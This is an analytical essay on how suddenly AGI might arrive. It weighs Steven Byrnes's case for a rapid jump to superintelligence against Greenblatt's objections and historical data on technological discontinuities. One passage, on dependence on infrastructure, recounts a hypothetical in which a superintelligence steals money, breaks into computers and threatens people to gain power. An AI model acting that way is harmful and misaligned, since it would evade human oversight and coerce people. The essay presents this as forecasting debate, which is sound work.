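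If these systems are somewhat creative, then creativity comes in degrees, and Deutsch loses both his sharp line and his reason for expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. If they aren't creative at all, then programs that lack the ability Deutsch considers decisive can already settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for over 160 years. In that case, AI could become enormously powerful without ever becoming AGI in his sense.

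## Steven Byrnes: a skeptic of language models who expects a sudden jump

Deutsch thinks AGI may be a single idea away, but he doesn't expect it to be far more powerful than people. Steven Byrnes also thinks a fairly simple idea is missing, and he expects superintelligence within about two years of the first sign that someone has found it. Byrnes is a physicist by training who has worked on AGI safety since 2021, now at the Astera Institute. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that reinforcement learning, extra software or anything else won't take language models to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever." ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.)

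Byrnes expects a sudden jump partly because of his doubts about language models. He thinks they became useful early because they copy people, and that the method that replaces them won't have this advantage. He expects the new method to look useless for a long time, until it is almost finished. His argument shows that a scaling skeptic can expect a sudden jump without contradiction. Its weakest step is the claim that nobody will get years of use out of a crude, expensive version first.

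### Why copying people gives a smooth start

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word, and the model writes by outputting those predictions. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said that nothing in biology learns this way. A child who hears a word still has to work out how to move her mouth to produce it. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?", whereas a language model in training becomes more likely to say what Bob said.

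Copying makes a system useful early, because even a mediocre copy of a competent person can do some work. Byrnes thinks people get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning and planning, in which they try to achieve something and learn from what happens. This lets them surpass their teachers. Children who grew up without a grammatical language invented one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes thinks a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do this.

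A commenter on the essay pointed to a 2017 experiment in which simulated agents that had seen no human language learned to send each other meaningful signals. Byrnes replied that those agents weren't language models and didn't learn by imitation. The experiment therefore fits his view that other methods can invent things, though it weakens any claim that neural networks can't invent.

Byrnes told Liron that the reinforcement learning developers use on language models adds little compared with pretraining. He cited a paper in which a model without this training usually found the right answer within a thousand attempts, while the trained version found it on the first. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. By the same measure, pretraining supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. He added that he doesn't know what the leading companies do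 in private.

The number of bits learned is a poor measure of usefulness, however. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time, using only steps it could already take.

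### The simple core of intelligence

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence comes from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and the regions that handle sight, language and planning look much the same. Byrnes infers that one learning method does all of these jobs. He also thinks the cortex starts out more or less random, so people have to learn most of the knowledge it ends up holding.

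The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which is small, and they changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets, which had no clear connection to life on the African savanna. So there is a general learning method compact enough to fit in the genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict one another and simulations based on them can do very little. Byrnes concludes that nobody has found the method yet.

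He uses robots to illustrate how different an AI with this method would be. Suppose a company wants AI to control a new kind of robot. Economists expect engineers to develop the software for it, and people who believe in scaling expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes expects nobody to develop such software, because a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and an AGI could too. The world's 8 billion human brains share roughly one design, and nobody has to redesign the brain before someone can take up a new trade.

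### Byrnes's numbers

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Time until AGI, from mid-2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Hardware to train and run a human-level AGI | About one gaming graphics card |
| Computing used in training | At most a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks on about ten data-center chips |
| Research from first impressive result to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
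| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

The computing figures are roughly consistent. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten Nvidia H100 chips can together do about 10^16 calculations a second, so they would need 2 million seconds, or 23 days, to do that many. Byrnes says training might take many months on a single gaming card.

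Memory is a bigger problem. A commenter noted that the brain has an estimated 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even an AGI with a hundredth as many connections, at two bits each, would need 250 gigabytes.

If the commenter is right, one gaming card is far too little, and Byrnes is wrong to fear that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. But a sudden jump could happen even if the method needed much more hardware. The full 100 terabytes would fit on about 700 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run about 140 copies on the day it got the method working.

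Byrnes is unsure of his dates. He doesn't rule out 2030, because language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build data centers or train thousands of engineers. Based on what he sees of current research, he doubts AGI will take less than five years. Another commenter objected that language models are the only reason anyone expects AGI soon, so a person who dismisses them has no grounds for expecting a better method within ten years. Ryan Greenblatt answered that experiments are getting cheaper. He estimated that the computing a brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 by 2030. He still gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress on language models stalled.

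### Why the new method would be nearly finished when people noticed it

Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. It had no human games to copy, so human level was not a special point in its progress. Byrnes expects AGI to improve in the same way, because whatever could stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

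Once an AI reached human level, its developers could easily improve it by running it faster, giving it more artificial neurons, or making a million copies that share what they learn. Byrnes doesn't think the resulting AI would know everything. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, then spend a day reading and experimenting and end up understanding it better than any expert.

The sudden jump Byrnes expects doesn't require recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) would fall so far that research effort wouldn't have to rise. AI 2027 and Eliezer Yudkowsky both give AI doing AI research a large role. But Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would already be good at everything else, so the dangerous part would be over, and self-improvement would only shorten the last stage. At the low end of his range, a single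 training run takes an obscure method to superintelligence, perhaps within a week of anyone recognizing its importance.

This jump is sudden partly because of how Byrnes defines its start. He counts a method as impressive once it does something that existing AI can't. Suppose a new method gains 10 points of ability a year and becomes superintelligent at 100. If no other AI existed, people might notice it at 20 points, eight years before superintelligence. If language models are already at 80, people will notice it only two years before, even though the method improves at the same rate in both cases. So the better language models get, the less warning people will have before the method that replaces them becomes superintelligent.

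That makes Byrnes's position easier to defend, since it doesn't require research to speed up suddenly. He compares the new method to probabilistic programming today, a field most people ignore, with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. But a careful observer might therefore see the jump coming by following the obscure field instead of waiting for its method to beat language models.

Byrnes also expects the effects to come suddenly. He thinks superintelligence will appear before developers have released the earlier versions, or even used them much themselves, because engineers could always spend that time improving the system instead. He told Liron that he expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment, nearly the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

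A commenter objected that even a superintelligence would depend for a year or more on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Byrnes answered that it could quickly earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire, persuade or threaten people to do what it wanted. Slow adoption wouldn't hold back an AI that did this, because it wouldn't need approval from a hospital or a bank. But Byrnes is assuming that the AI would seek power, which is a separate question from how fast its abilities grow.

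### How far AlphaZero supports the argument

Greenblatt checked the comparison against the records of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computing as by hour 15, which looks like strong support for Byrnes.

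Greenblatt warned that comparing points within a single training run can make progress look too fast. The version that became strongest used a larger network, and it seems to have needed more computing than smaller networks to reach the same levels. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing if developers chose the best network size at each stage. Computers also took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, and some of the programs from those years did well by using human games and rules of thumb.

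Even so, by his figures, a large company would face little delay, because 300 times the computing of Byrnes's ten chips is 3,000 chips. The history of chess and Go is better evidence for a gradual rise, because for years those games had programs that were useful but weaker than the best people. Byrnes would say that language models correspond to those programs and the new method to AlphaZero.

### Would weaker versions come first?

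Paul Christiano argues that progress will be gradual because a weaker version of any powerful technology usually comes first, and people use it. Byrnes considers a version of this argument against his own view. If developers can easily improve an AI by making it faster or larger, or by running more copies, they could do so before it reaches human level, to make up for its faults. An AI that thinks badly but very fast would then be useful early, and progress would be smooth.

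Byrnes replies that if progress is going to be slow, something must be slowing it down, so people who expect slow progress can't claim that each ingredient is easy to add: "you can't say that about every ingredient!" The obstacle would have to allow impressive results from the method, yet still prevent superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects they would find the missing tricks in the roughly 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works, which would start to make sense once someone understood the main idea.

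Greenblatt named efficiency as an obstacle. He expects the new method to start out needing perhaps a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and to take years to catch up. By Byrnes's own numbers, a version a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes expects would need about as much computing as GPT-4 did, which a large company could have paid for in 2022. So someone could run a crude version in a data center long before anyone could fit the method on a gaming card. If efficiency then improved tenfold a year, people would have three years to change the world with the crude version before the efficient one arrived.

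This is a good answer to the challenge, and it makes a superintelligence in a basement unlikely. It is a weaker argument against a sudden arrival at human level, because the large company might take the method from obscurity to human level in one expensive training run, with gradual progress coming only afterwards. Byrnes would also object that researchers usually make a method efficient while it is still a toy. When another commenter hoped that brain-like systems would "learn badly before they learn well," he replied that this stage has been going on for decades, and that such systems will do little of importance until it is nearly over.

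Greenblatt also expected companies to combine the new method with imitation, which would make early versions more useful. Byrnes doubted that this would help. He argued that if a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob said, she would probably understand less. Greenblatt replied that developers could use human data in cleverer ways. His argument seems stronger here, because a system using the new method could query a language model, learn from its explanations or use it to grade attempts, without copying it word for word.

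Greenblatt also argued that if language models are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, as Byrnes suggests, they should automate a large share of human work before the new method overtakes them, and the overtaking should take a year or two and a lot of computing. That change would still be fast, but AI would already have transformed the world before it happened. Public models can now complete some day-long software tasks, so late 2026 looks more like Greenblatt's version than a world "not wildly different" from that of 2025.

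Greenblatt gave odds for two kinds of jump:

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| A small team with under 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI | About 3% |
| A sudden advance worth at least two years of normal AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| The same kind of advance at any time before extreme superintelligence | About 20% |

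Greenblatt's 3% doesn't measure how far he disagrees with Byrnes, because it covers an event that takes at most two weeks, while Byrnes allows up to two years. Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, because people who expected a small group to build AGI in secret didn't predict it. He thinks this evidence should shift the odds by about two to one, so someone who was 90% sure that a small group would build AGI in secret would drop to about 82%. A shift of that size seems about right, given that companies are spending heavily on one method and Byrnes expects danger from another.

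### One core or twenty parts?

Another commenter argued from evolution against the idea of a single core. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears. So the brain's learning method should consist of many separate improvements, say twenty, that each made some animal a bit smarter. Researchers might find a few of these, build a proto-AGI, and then need years to find the rest.

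Byrnes replied that this doesn't undermine his claim, because a brain-like AI with a few parts missing would still do nothing that language models can't, and would become impressive only near the end of its development. A third commenter supported him with the example of steam engines. Engineers developed them through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place.

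Copying the brain's parts in the wrong order could produce a jump even if evolution was gradual. But the objector fairly asks why most of the work should come before the first impressive result rather than after it. If ten parts are enough to beat language models at something valuable and the other ten are just as hard to find, there will be plenty of warning. Byrnes's answer depends on language models being very hard to beat. He has good reasons to think they are, but those reasons don't show that a system able to beat them would be within 30 person-years of work of superintelligence.

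Other commenters doubted that the core is simple. One said that the brain is messier than a language model, so it is incoherent to cite the brain in arguing for something simpler. Byrnes means only the part of the brain that learns. The brain also contains instructions for which muscles to contract when a person vomits, for example, and nobody needs to copy those to build AGI. He also doesn't expect anyone to derive the method from the genome. He uses the genome's size only as a limit on how complicated the method can be.

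A commenter who also doubted the core pointed to newer networks such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which match the transformer but don't clearly beat it. The commenter reasoned that if very different designs perform equally well, perhaps design hardly matters and most gains come from scaling. The commenter also suspected that transformers already are the simple core, since they can be described in a short text, and that people reject them because they expected something more mysterious. Someone else replied that the designs may share a limit because they share a general approach.

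That answer is better. Developers usually train all these networks to predict the next word of similar text, so comparing them tests their architecture much more than how they learn. Byrnes expects the new method to learn differently, so we can't judge how it would do by comparing transformers with Mamba. The comparison does suggest that researchers have explored a fairly narrow range of alternatives.

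Another commenter's objection was that an AGI might need a long childhood, as humans do. The commenter argued that even a perfect copy of the brain's method would be useless without about 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults, and noted that nobody has heard of a brilliant feral child. Byrnes agreed that a programmer would have to set up a suitable environment, but didn't think it would be hard. He suggested simulated tasks such as stacking blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. Curious people with a library or an internet connection can teach themselves to an expert level, and an AGI could do the same at more than a hundred times human speed. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where an AI can practice on a computer. It is less plausible for skills that people learn from other people, because those people can't answer questions a hundred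 times faster.

### Why hasn't anyone found it, and what the Riemann proof changes

Byrnes responds to the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone should have found the method already. He concedes that valuable inventions rarely arrive many years after they become possible, but he lists a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also thinks researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl gave them a simple framework for it.

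Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as one of his examples of a hard problem that no one had solved despite a large reward. The example still holds after the recent proof, because the problem took 167 years to solve. The proof also shows that an answer can exist for generations without anyone finding it, which Byrnes needed to show but couldn't while the problem was open.

Two other parts of his argument do suffer. Byrnes had said that a very hard problem can have a short, elegant solution, and he hoped to say the same of intelligence. The Lean proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Lean proofs spell out every tiny step, so the idea behind this one is much shorter, and someone may yet find an elegant version. For now, though, the example gives at least as much support to people who think hard problems stay unsolved because their solutions are complicated.

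Claude also helped to find the proof, which is relevant to the objection that language models will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes thought they would remain ordinary research tools. But if they can make a crucial suggestion on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, they might make one on how the cortex learns. The comparison isn't exact, because Lean can check a proof, while the only way to check a theory of learning is to build it and see whether it works. Still, the small training runs Byrnes expects would need fairly little compute, and being able to test ideas so easily makes it harder for him to deny that language models could help find the method.

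His second answer is that he doesn't much care who finds the method. He wants to know what happens afterwards, and a method invented by Claude would be just as dangerous as one invented by a graduate student. That is reasonable for someone who works on safety, but who finds it matters more when estimating speed. Help from language models could shorten the wait, and it would also let the companies that own them act on the discovery at once.

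### What Byrnes changed his mind about in 2026

Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau." He told Liron that the word was never right, because it implies that they stop improving at everything. Chess engines keep getting better at chess without getting any closer to running a company. He now says that language models will never match a human brain in some respects. He also admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what they could do.

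Byrnes illustrates what he thinks language models lack by imagining millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in that position invented language, science and the world economy. He thinks the models would not, because they can't keep updating their weights with good new knowledge. He said they might invent one new mathematical concept, but couldn't play with it for months and then build a field on it.

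A commenter on the interview suggested training each new model on what a million copies of the last one had learned, much like the pooling that Patel described. Byrnes replied that the models would make mistakes, train on them and become confident in them, so they would get dumber over time. His claim is much stronger for subjects where nothing can filter out the mistakes than for mathematics, where a proof checker should reject them.

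The revised position is harder to refute. A plateau would have shown up on a chart of AI progress, and none has. Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, although a smaller version would be possible, such as giving AI systems a year to develop a new field of mathematics without human help. Even after this revision, he still expected the next method to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in less than one.

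He also agreed with Liron's comparison between airplanes and rockets. A better heat shield brings a rocket closer to working but does nothing for an airplane. In the same way, research on the next method may not improve language models, so people dismiss it, and a jump could then take experts by surprise. The comparison also counts slightly against Byrnes, because engineers spent decades building and testing larger and larger rockets before one reached orbit.

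### Have language models improved through thousands of small inventions?

Greenblatt's case for a slow rise relies partly on language models, which seem to have become far more efficient through years of accumulated improvements. If the next method needs as many improvements, 30 person-years won't be nearly enough. During their exchange, Byrnes asked what those improvements were. He gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026, and in July he added a note about it to the original essay.

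Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually high. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about fourfold each year, or roughly 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning method have cut it less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes most of the rest to better training data, better use of particular chips, and double counting. He says he has no experience of training language models and felt odd correcting Amodei.

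As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests this breakdown of the savings:

| Source of savings | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
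| All together | 600 |

These factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. If he is right, better learning methods made training only about 5 times cheaper in seven years.

Much of his evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They started from an estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. In its summary, their research group, MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the gains to a few innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows.

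Byrnes concludes that people working on a new kind of AI get close to its best possible efficiency fairly quickly, without thousands of person-years of small inventions. In the July note he adds that any long series of improvements that language models needed came from their reliance on data and computing. A brain-like method would rely on neither, and its small training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster. He calls the history of language models weak evidence either way.

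Other estimates disagree with his. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. That figure includes training after pretraining, which Byrnes mostly counts separately, so both estimates could be right. But a company trying to catch up with a rival benefits from every kind of improvement. If the next method also needs its own version of all this later work, turning a promising result into a superintelligence will take longer than Byrnes expects.

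The finding about scale also complicates Byrnes's case, because it can support an argument either for or against a sudden jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which such innovations can make more or less plausible depending on what else a person believes. If a new method shows its advantage only with a lot of computing, researchers with small budgets could overlook it for years, and the first company to try it at full size might be surprised by the results. But such a method wouldn't run on a gaming card, and the small, cheap experiments that Byrnes expects to produce fast progress would miss the most important gains.

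## How suddenly earlier changes of method arrived

Both sides of the debate about speed appeal to history. Byrnes points to AlphaZero, Narayanan and Kapoor to the electrification of factories, and Karpathy to a growth rate that computers never visibly changed. A large collection of cases is better evidence, because anyone can find one case that fits their view.

The historical record partly supports both sides. Large jumps are uncommon across technology in general, but many of them happened when a new method overtook an old one. Within AI, AlexNet and the transformer put their fields only about three to six years ahead, and most people outside those fields noticed much later.

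### Counting jumps in years

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues looked for technologies that had advanced abruptly, to help judge whether AI might do the same. They took candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures for it.

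The researchers measured a jump by how many years early it came, compared with the previous trend. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump "large" if it came at least 100 years early, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly didn't fit it.

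They examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them. Six of the ten were:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
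| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes then improved for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic speed record, because none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross. When one could, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Byrnes expects something similar from the method that replaces language models. Grace thinks a person who had followed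 the progress of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump, which suggests that some people could predict other such jumps.

Several of the jumps were less useful than they look. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable worked for only about a month. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power.

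The sample has serious limits. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, so they are hardly independent. Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years' progress. An independent search by Nuño Sempere had similar results, finding "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

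### A thousand-year jump in 2026

The schoolbook method of multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, with *n* rows each takes about *n*^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger matrices lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 1990 others had lowered it to 2.3755.

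Progress then nearly stopped. According to Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, all the improvements of the past 40 years came from one technique, the laser method. In August 2026 they lowered the record exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, partly by increasing the number of adjustable quantities in their calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million. Theorists had already proved that a wide class of such techniques could never get below 2.3078.

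Within two months, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.258 and then to 2.25, using ideas from the multiplication of polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how outside researchers re-proved the result. It also covers a November paper in which OpenAI formalizes the exponent in Lean and presents a proof that no method can do better.

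The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 0.121. Its size in years depends on the earlier period that supplies the rate:

| Earlier period | Average fall per year | Years needed to fall by 0.121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to August 2026 | 0.00012 | About 1,000 |
| 1969 to August 2026 | 0.0077 | About 16 |
| 1969 to 1990 | 0.021 | About 6 |

The thousand-year figure is correct, and 36 nearly flat years are a good reason to use the first row. But someone who treats the whole period since Strassen as one uneven trend would call this a 16-year jump. The result depends at least as much on which trend is chosen as on how the jump is measured.

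The new method also shows how an idea can go from useless to record-breaking without any sharp change in the idea itself. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version that gets *c* + 2 polynomial products out of *c* multiplications, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. For a given *c*, it can get as close as anyone likes to this exponent:

1.5 × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

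| *c* | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.26 |
| No limit | 2.25 |

The method is worse at *c* = 5 than what people had in 1990, but at *c* = 10 it already beats the record from August, and improving it further only requires a larger *c*. Someone who followed only the record would have seen no sign of the method until it broke the record.

None of this makes computers faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become endlessly large, and leaves out any fixed multiplier. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its multiplier is enormous. If it were a million times Strassen's, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 58 billion rows, which no computer could hold. OpenAI's original proof doesn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October release, notes that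 the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

The case is still a warning to scaling skeptics who expect AGI to arrive gradually. Anyone who said in August that the laser method would never reach 2.25 was right, but could not have known from this that another method would reach it by October. The comparison with AGI is loose, though, because a proof is worthless until it is complete, so theorems arrive all at once. Companies can sell AI systems that fall short of AGI.

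### AlexNet, 2012

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs labeled photographs. The best entry in 2010 got 28.2% wrong, and in 2011 every team still got at least 25% wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had pioneered, got 16.4% wrong while the other teams stayed above 25%.

People often treat AlexNet as the moment deep learning arrived. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that its improvement equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming the error rate had been falling steadily. But cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so the paper also uses two scales that account for this, which give four and six years. All three estimates are based on a trend from only two contests.

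Researchers adopted deep learning very quickly. A plot in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two ImageNet entries used it in 2012, but almost all did a year later. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the better of two people tested on the same task got 5.1% wrong. Programs did better than that in 2015, so AI took about three years after the change of method to match a careful person on one narrow test.

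The wider effects were slower and less predictable. Phones soon sorted photographs by what was in them, but radiologists are still in demand, even though Hinton expected deep learning to outperform them by 2021.

### AlphaZero, 2017

Few examples of machine learning look more like a sudden jump than AlphaZero. It started with the rules of chess and random moves, and DeepMind reported that it overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of playing against itself.

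Yet the best machine chess improved much less than AlphaZero itself did. In DeepMind's first 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the chess rating scale. A beginner is thousands of points below Stockfish, so nearly all of AlphaZero's improvement over four hours only brought it to a level that other programs had taken decades to reach.

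The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress. According to Grace, the trend was so regular that a point only four years ahead of it, in 2008, stands out. AlphaZero doesn't appear in those ratings because DeepMind never released it. AI Impacts had also wanted to check Go. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes its list of promising projects, where it described recent Go programs, adjusted for their hardware, as a "particularly important" case.

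Byrnes and his critics can therefore both cite AlphaZero. It shows that a new method can pass through the whole human range in an afternoon, as Byrnes expects of AGI, but also that this needn't transform anything if older methods have already surpassed humans. Greenblatt made a similar point about language models and their successor.

AlphaZero had little effect outside board games for years, because few jobs let a program practice safely millions of times. Reinforcement learning became important to language models only later.

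### The transformer, 2017

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, nearly five and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The design spread among researchers long before it changed most people's lives.

To estimate the size of the improvement, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trends for both designs, they estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient at the largest scales of 2017, and that even an early version of it would be 352 times as efficient at the scales of 2023.

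The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth. That is similar to AlexNet's lead and far short of the hundred years that count as a large jump. The estimate is rough, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and researchers have put much less effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale.

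Much of the delay before ChatGPT came from the time it took to scale up computing. GPT-4 used about a million times as much computing as the largest transformer of 2017. A successor found in 2027 could skip that wait because of the overhang, so this history probably overstates how long the next method would take to become useful. But some of the delay came from developing other additions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists techniques that made it practical for models to handle long texts, as well as training from human feedback, which ChatGPT depended on heavily. A new method could also need a few such additions, although today's researchers would have a better idea of what to look for.

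### Did the gains come from a few big changes or many small ones?

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagreed about whether language models improved through a few large changes or many small ones. The question matters because the next method might follow the same pattern.

Gundlach and colleagues, who credit a few large changes, put numbers on them in the latest version of their paper. It explains a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, short of the 22,000-fold estimate they started from. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

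| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 |
| Balancing network size and training text better | 3.7 |
| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6 |

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72%, and the first two rows together account for 88%. The paper concludes that progress looks more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

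The change in the second row corrected a mistake. Developers had been using too much of their extra computing power for bigger networks and too little for more text. Byrnes suggests that nobody noticed until 2022 because the mistake did little harm in small training runs, and finding it meant paying for many large ones. If the next method has hidden mistakes of this kind, a company with a large data center could find them faster than a university.

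Byrnes also explains why the usual estimates look smooth. In his example, developers switch to the transformer in 2018, when it is *N* times as efficient as an LSTM, then change only the amount of computing for seven years. By 2025 the transformer's advantage has grown to 10*N*. A researcher who compares every model with an LSTM will report tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018, although nobody has improved the algorithm. Gundlach's team makes the same point with two baselines. One series of modern models gains about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers.

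Better training text is a rival explanation. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters call whatever computing power can't explain "algorithmic progress", and that much of it is really better data. This conflicts less with the experiments by Gundlach's team than it seems to, because they measured how well models predict text, while good data may do more for the tasks people care about. If Millidge is right, that supports Byrnes's argument that a brain-like method could skip much of this work.

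Image recognition fits Byrnes's account less well. He writes that he hadn't checked whether ImageNet was different, and it seems to be. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms for image recognition had the same effect as doubling computing every nine months. Some of this may come from the choice of baseline, as with language models. But it is evidence that a new method can win its first contest with a great deal of improvement still to come, and Byrnes's short takeoff requires most of that improvement to have happened by then.

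### How likely a jump is, going by the past

The simplest base rate comes from Grace. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. That is the chance of a jump in a given period, whether or not anything important depends on it. For someone who assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, the relevant figure is the share of all progress that came in such jumps, which was 14%. Because the sample favors trends with jumps, about 14% is a generous starting estimate of the chance of reaching AGI in a jump of that size.

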